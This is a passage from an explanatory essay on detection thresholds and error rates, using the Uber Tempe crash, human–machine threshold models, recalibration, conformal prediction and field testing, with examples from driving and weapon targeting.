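The changing label was so harmful because the program used it to predict where the object would go. Each time the label changed, the program discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that objects labelled "other" would stay still. She had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds, but the program never had enough history under one label to detect this.

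A stricter threshold for labels would not have solved this. If the program had needed more certainty before labelling something a vehicle or a bicycle, it would have labelled her "other" more often, and so kept treating her as stationary. Labelling her correctly would not necessarily have helped either, because the program could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure her movement.

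With 1.2 seconds left, the program detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of any emergency that required very hard braking, defined as a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden change in deceleration. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the program could check the hazard or plan another path, or the human operator could take over. The program did not alert her when the delay began.

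Such a delay works like a higher threshold, since the car brakes only if the evidence of danger lasts. It avoids some false positives, but when the danger is real the car keeps moving towards it, in this case for about 19 metres. When the delay ended, the program still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

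The delay probably made less difference than the changing labels. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked within the program's own limits as soon as the program identified the emergency, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard no later than 3.5 seconds after the first detection, about two seconds before the impact. At that point the program predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

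The rule against braking merely to soften a collision also implied a value judgement, that a crash at 20 mph was no better than one at 39. Uber later allowed the program to brake in such cases, phased out the delay, and had the program keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed.

### Adding a person

Uber relied on its operator to catch the program's mistakes. How well such an arrangement works depends on both the person's threshold and the machine's, and Douer and Meyer calculate how the two should combine.

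In their model, the operator uses the machine's verdict to update the odds of a target, then applies the usual rule to her own reading, which gives her two cutoffs. Suppose she and the machine both have a d′ of 2, 50 of 1,000 objects are targets, and a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss. The machine flags every object with a reading above 0, producing 42 correct flags and 151 false ones. A flagged object therefore has a 22 per cent chance of being a target, and an unflagged one about 1 per cent.

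For a flagged object, the odds against a target are about 3.6 to 1, so the operator needs a likelihood ratio of 9 × 3.6, or about 32, from her own reading. That corresponds to a cutoff of 1.74. For an unflagged object, she needs a likelihood ratio of about 900, which corresponds to a cutoff of 3.40. Without the machine, her cutoff would be 2.57.

The machine's threshold is the same in every row of the next table, but the results depend heavily on the operator.

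| What the operator does | Targets attacked | Other objects attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag and nothing else | 42 | 151 |
| Uses cutoffs of 1.74 and 3.40 | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| Attacks only flagged objects with her own reading above 2.57 | 2.4 | 0.03 |

The operator also has to know where the machine's threshold is. Suppose its developers raise it from 0 to 1, so that a flag becomes stronger evidence. An operator who knows this should lower her own cutoff for flagged objects from 1.74 to 1.03, and she and the machine will then attack about 13 targets. If nobody tells her and she keeps her old cutoffs, they will attack only 6. An update meant to make the machine more careful could therefore make the whole system much more cautious than anyone intended.

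Douer and Meyer also measure how much of the decision comes from the person. They divide the uncertainty that remains about the final action once the machine's output is known by the total uncertainty about the action. The result is 1 if the output makes no difference and 0 if it fully determines the action. When the machine is set to the operator's own values for the outcomes, the person's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's. The share can rise again if the two sets of values differ greatly, because a rational operator gives less weight to recommendations based on someone else's priorities. In one case with a much more sensitive machine, it rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

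These figures assume an operator who is rational, knows exactly how good the machine is and makes errors unrelated to the machine's. Real people tend to adjust too little. In experiments published in 1998, W. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil had people sort simple visual patterns into two categories, and varied how common each category was and how much a correct answer earned. People moved their cutoffs in the right direction but usually not far enough, and they fell further short when the payoffs changed than when the category frequencies changed.

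An operator who adjusts her cutoff too little can make many more mistaken attacks. Suppose an unaided operator treats the two errors as equally bad, and her commander then tells her that a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss. With 50 targets among 1,000 objects, her cutoff should rise from 1.47 to 2.57. If she moves it only halfway, to 2.02, she will attack whenever the probability that an object is a target is at least 0.75, as though a false positive were three times as bad as a miss. She will make about 1.2 mistaken attacks for every 1,000 objects instead of 0.17.

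People also respond to how rare targets are, sometimes in ways their employer would not want. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Demanding more evidence for rarer targets is right if the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays the same. But an airport that wants its staff to find almost every weapon, however rare, needs them not to demand more evidence when weapons are rare.

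The NTSB found that the Uber operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The investigators considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. By this account, making a machine more reliable can make the person supervising it less attentive. Uber had added to the problem five months before the crash by cutting the operators in each car from two to one.

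### Recalibration

Correcting scores against records of past cases makes them trustworthy for similar new cases, but may do little for different ones. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) recalibrated detectors' estimates of whether a box drawn on an image was empty. Calibration error fell from 0.99 to 0.002 for boxes of the size used to fit the correction, but for other sizes it was about as high as before.

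Changes in light or focus cause similar problems. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) found that standard corrections reduced error but worked less well on dark or blurred images. The program's confidence distinguished these images from ordinary ones little better than chance, so the agent could not rely on it to detect the change in conditions. The paper's method uses a separate model to measure how unusual the images are and adjusts the confidence accordingly, which cut the overall error by more than half.

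If only the base rate has changed and the new rate is known, the correction needs no new records. In the example above, multiplying the reported odds of 9 to 1 by 19/199 gives the correct odds of 0.86 to 1. This assumes that targets and other objects still look as they did before.

Often nobody knows the new base rate. *Have I Seen Enough?* found that repairing its probe required labelled examples from the new setting. The labels helped only when the base rate had changed and otherwise made accuracy slightly worse, and a user might not know whether it had changed. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* adds that miscalibration can differ between types of object and between large and small ones, so a single correction for the whole program may improve some scores and worsen others.

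### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can guarantee an average error rate even if the scores are not calibrated. In a version called conformal risk control, the user sets a budget, such as missing an average of no more than 20 per cent of the objects in an image. The method then finds the highest threshold that stays within the budget on a set of labelled images. To allow for chance, it adds an imaginary image in which the detector misses everything:

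(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20,

where n is the number of labelled images. With 99 images, the detector may miss an average of 19.2 per cent in them. With 9, it may miss only 11.1 per cent.

The guarantee depends on the new images being exchangeable with the labelled ones, as if someone had shuffled them together before setting some aside for calibration. Weather breaks this assumption because fog can last for hours. Taylor and colleagues tested the method on about 900 road images taken in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the method missed 25 per cent of objects in fog, above the allowed rate. Setting a separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rate at about 19 per cent in all four.

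The budget limits misses but not false alarms. The separate thresholds on those images produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. On another set of images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated at night brought misses back within the budget but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for all of them and still drive.

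Some miss budgets cannot be met, because Taylor and colleagues' detector never found 11 to 18 per cent of the objects, however low the threshold. Using a separate threshold for each condition also requires the agent to know which condition it is in, and their attempts to recognise the weather from the camera alone did not reliably detect fog. The study was small, and they have not yet tested combining the miss budget with a user's chosen penalty for false alarms.

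The user of a weapon might prefer to cap the share of non-targets it attacks. Conformal methods can do that too, but the implied cost ratio would still vary with the base rate, as it does under Neyman and Pearson's rule. The assumption that new images resemble the old ones is also harder to defend in war, because an enemy can change its camouflage or hide among civilian traffic so that they don't. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a 20 per cent limit on missed objects allows a detector to miss 10 per cent of the objects in four-fifths of images and 60 per cent in the rest.

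### Field tests and limits on use

Field tests measure errors directly, in the conditions where the agent will work. If an agent meets 3,000 non-targets and acts on none of them, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than the 0.018 per cent in the 1,000-object example, they would need about 17,000 non-targets without a mistake. Both figures assume that the non-targets are a random sample of those the agent will meet and that its errors are independent. Filming 17 lorries 1,000 times each would provide much weaker evidence, because errors on the same lorry would probably not be independent.

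A large number of tests may include few of the cases that matter. Uber's cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and their training covered such encounters, but the program had no way to predict them. The number of encounters with people crossing the road would have been a better measure of how well that danger had been tested than the number of trips.

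Recalibration, conformal prediction and field tests all need an agent's working conditions to stay close to those of the tests, and limits on where and when it operates help keep them close. These limits work only if they cover the conditions that matter. Uber allowed its program to drive only on mapped routes, at no more than 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow, but it did not restrict driving at night. The crash happened in the dark, on a dry road, on a mapped route and at under 45 mph, so the car was within all of the company's limits.

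Limits on how many times a weapon can look for targets or attack them also reduce the risk of mistakes. If each independent look has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false positive, stopping after 100 looks instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of at least one false positive from 63 to 9.5 per cent. A weapon that can fire only twice cannot make more than two mistaken attacks, whatever the weather, the base rate or the quality of its scores. A cap on attacks therefore gives a firmer guarantee than a cap on looks, although it does not limit how many people each attack kills.

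### Predicting how often the agent acts and errs

Suppose an agent meets N objects, a share b of which are targets. Let h be the share of targets on which it eventually acts, and f the share of other objects on which it eventually acts. On average,

correct actions = N × b × h

false positives = N × (1 − b) × f.

The threshold affects only h and f, which also depend on how well the sensor works in the conditions of use, how many looks the agent takes, how closely the errors of those looks are related, what the program does when a label changes, and how often a person approves or rejects its choices. A forecaster therefore needs to measure h and f for the whole system, including its operators, in the place where it will work. She also needs to estimate how many objects the system will encounter and what share of them are targets.

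The 1,000-object example shows how wrong a forecast based only on the threshold can be. With one look at each object, a cutoff of 2.57 gives 0.17 false positives on average. If dust or heat raises the readings of all the non-targets by half a standard deviation, the average rises to 1.0. If the agent also takes ten independent looks at each object and acts on any reading above the cutoff, the average rises to about 10, or 60 times the original forecast. An operator who rejected nine in ten of the agent's mistaken choices would bring the average back to 1.0, but the forecaster would also have to know how many correct choices the operator rejected.
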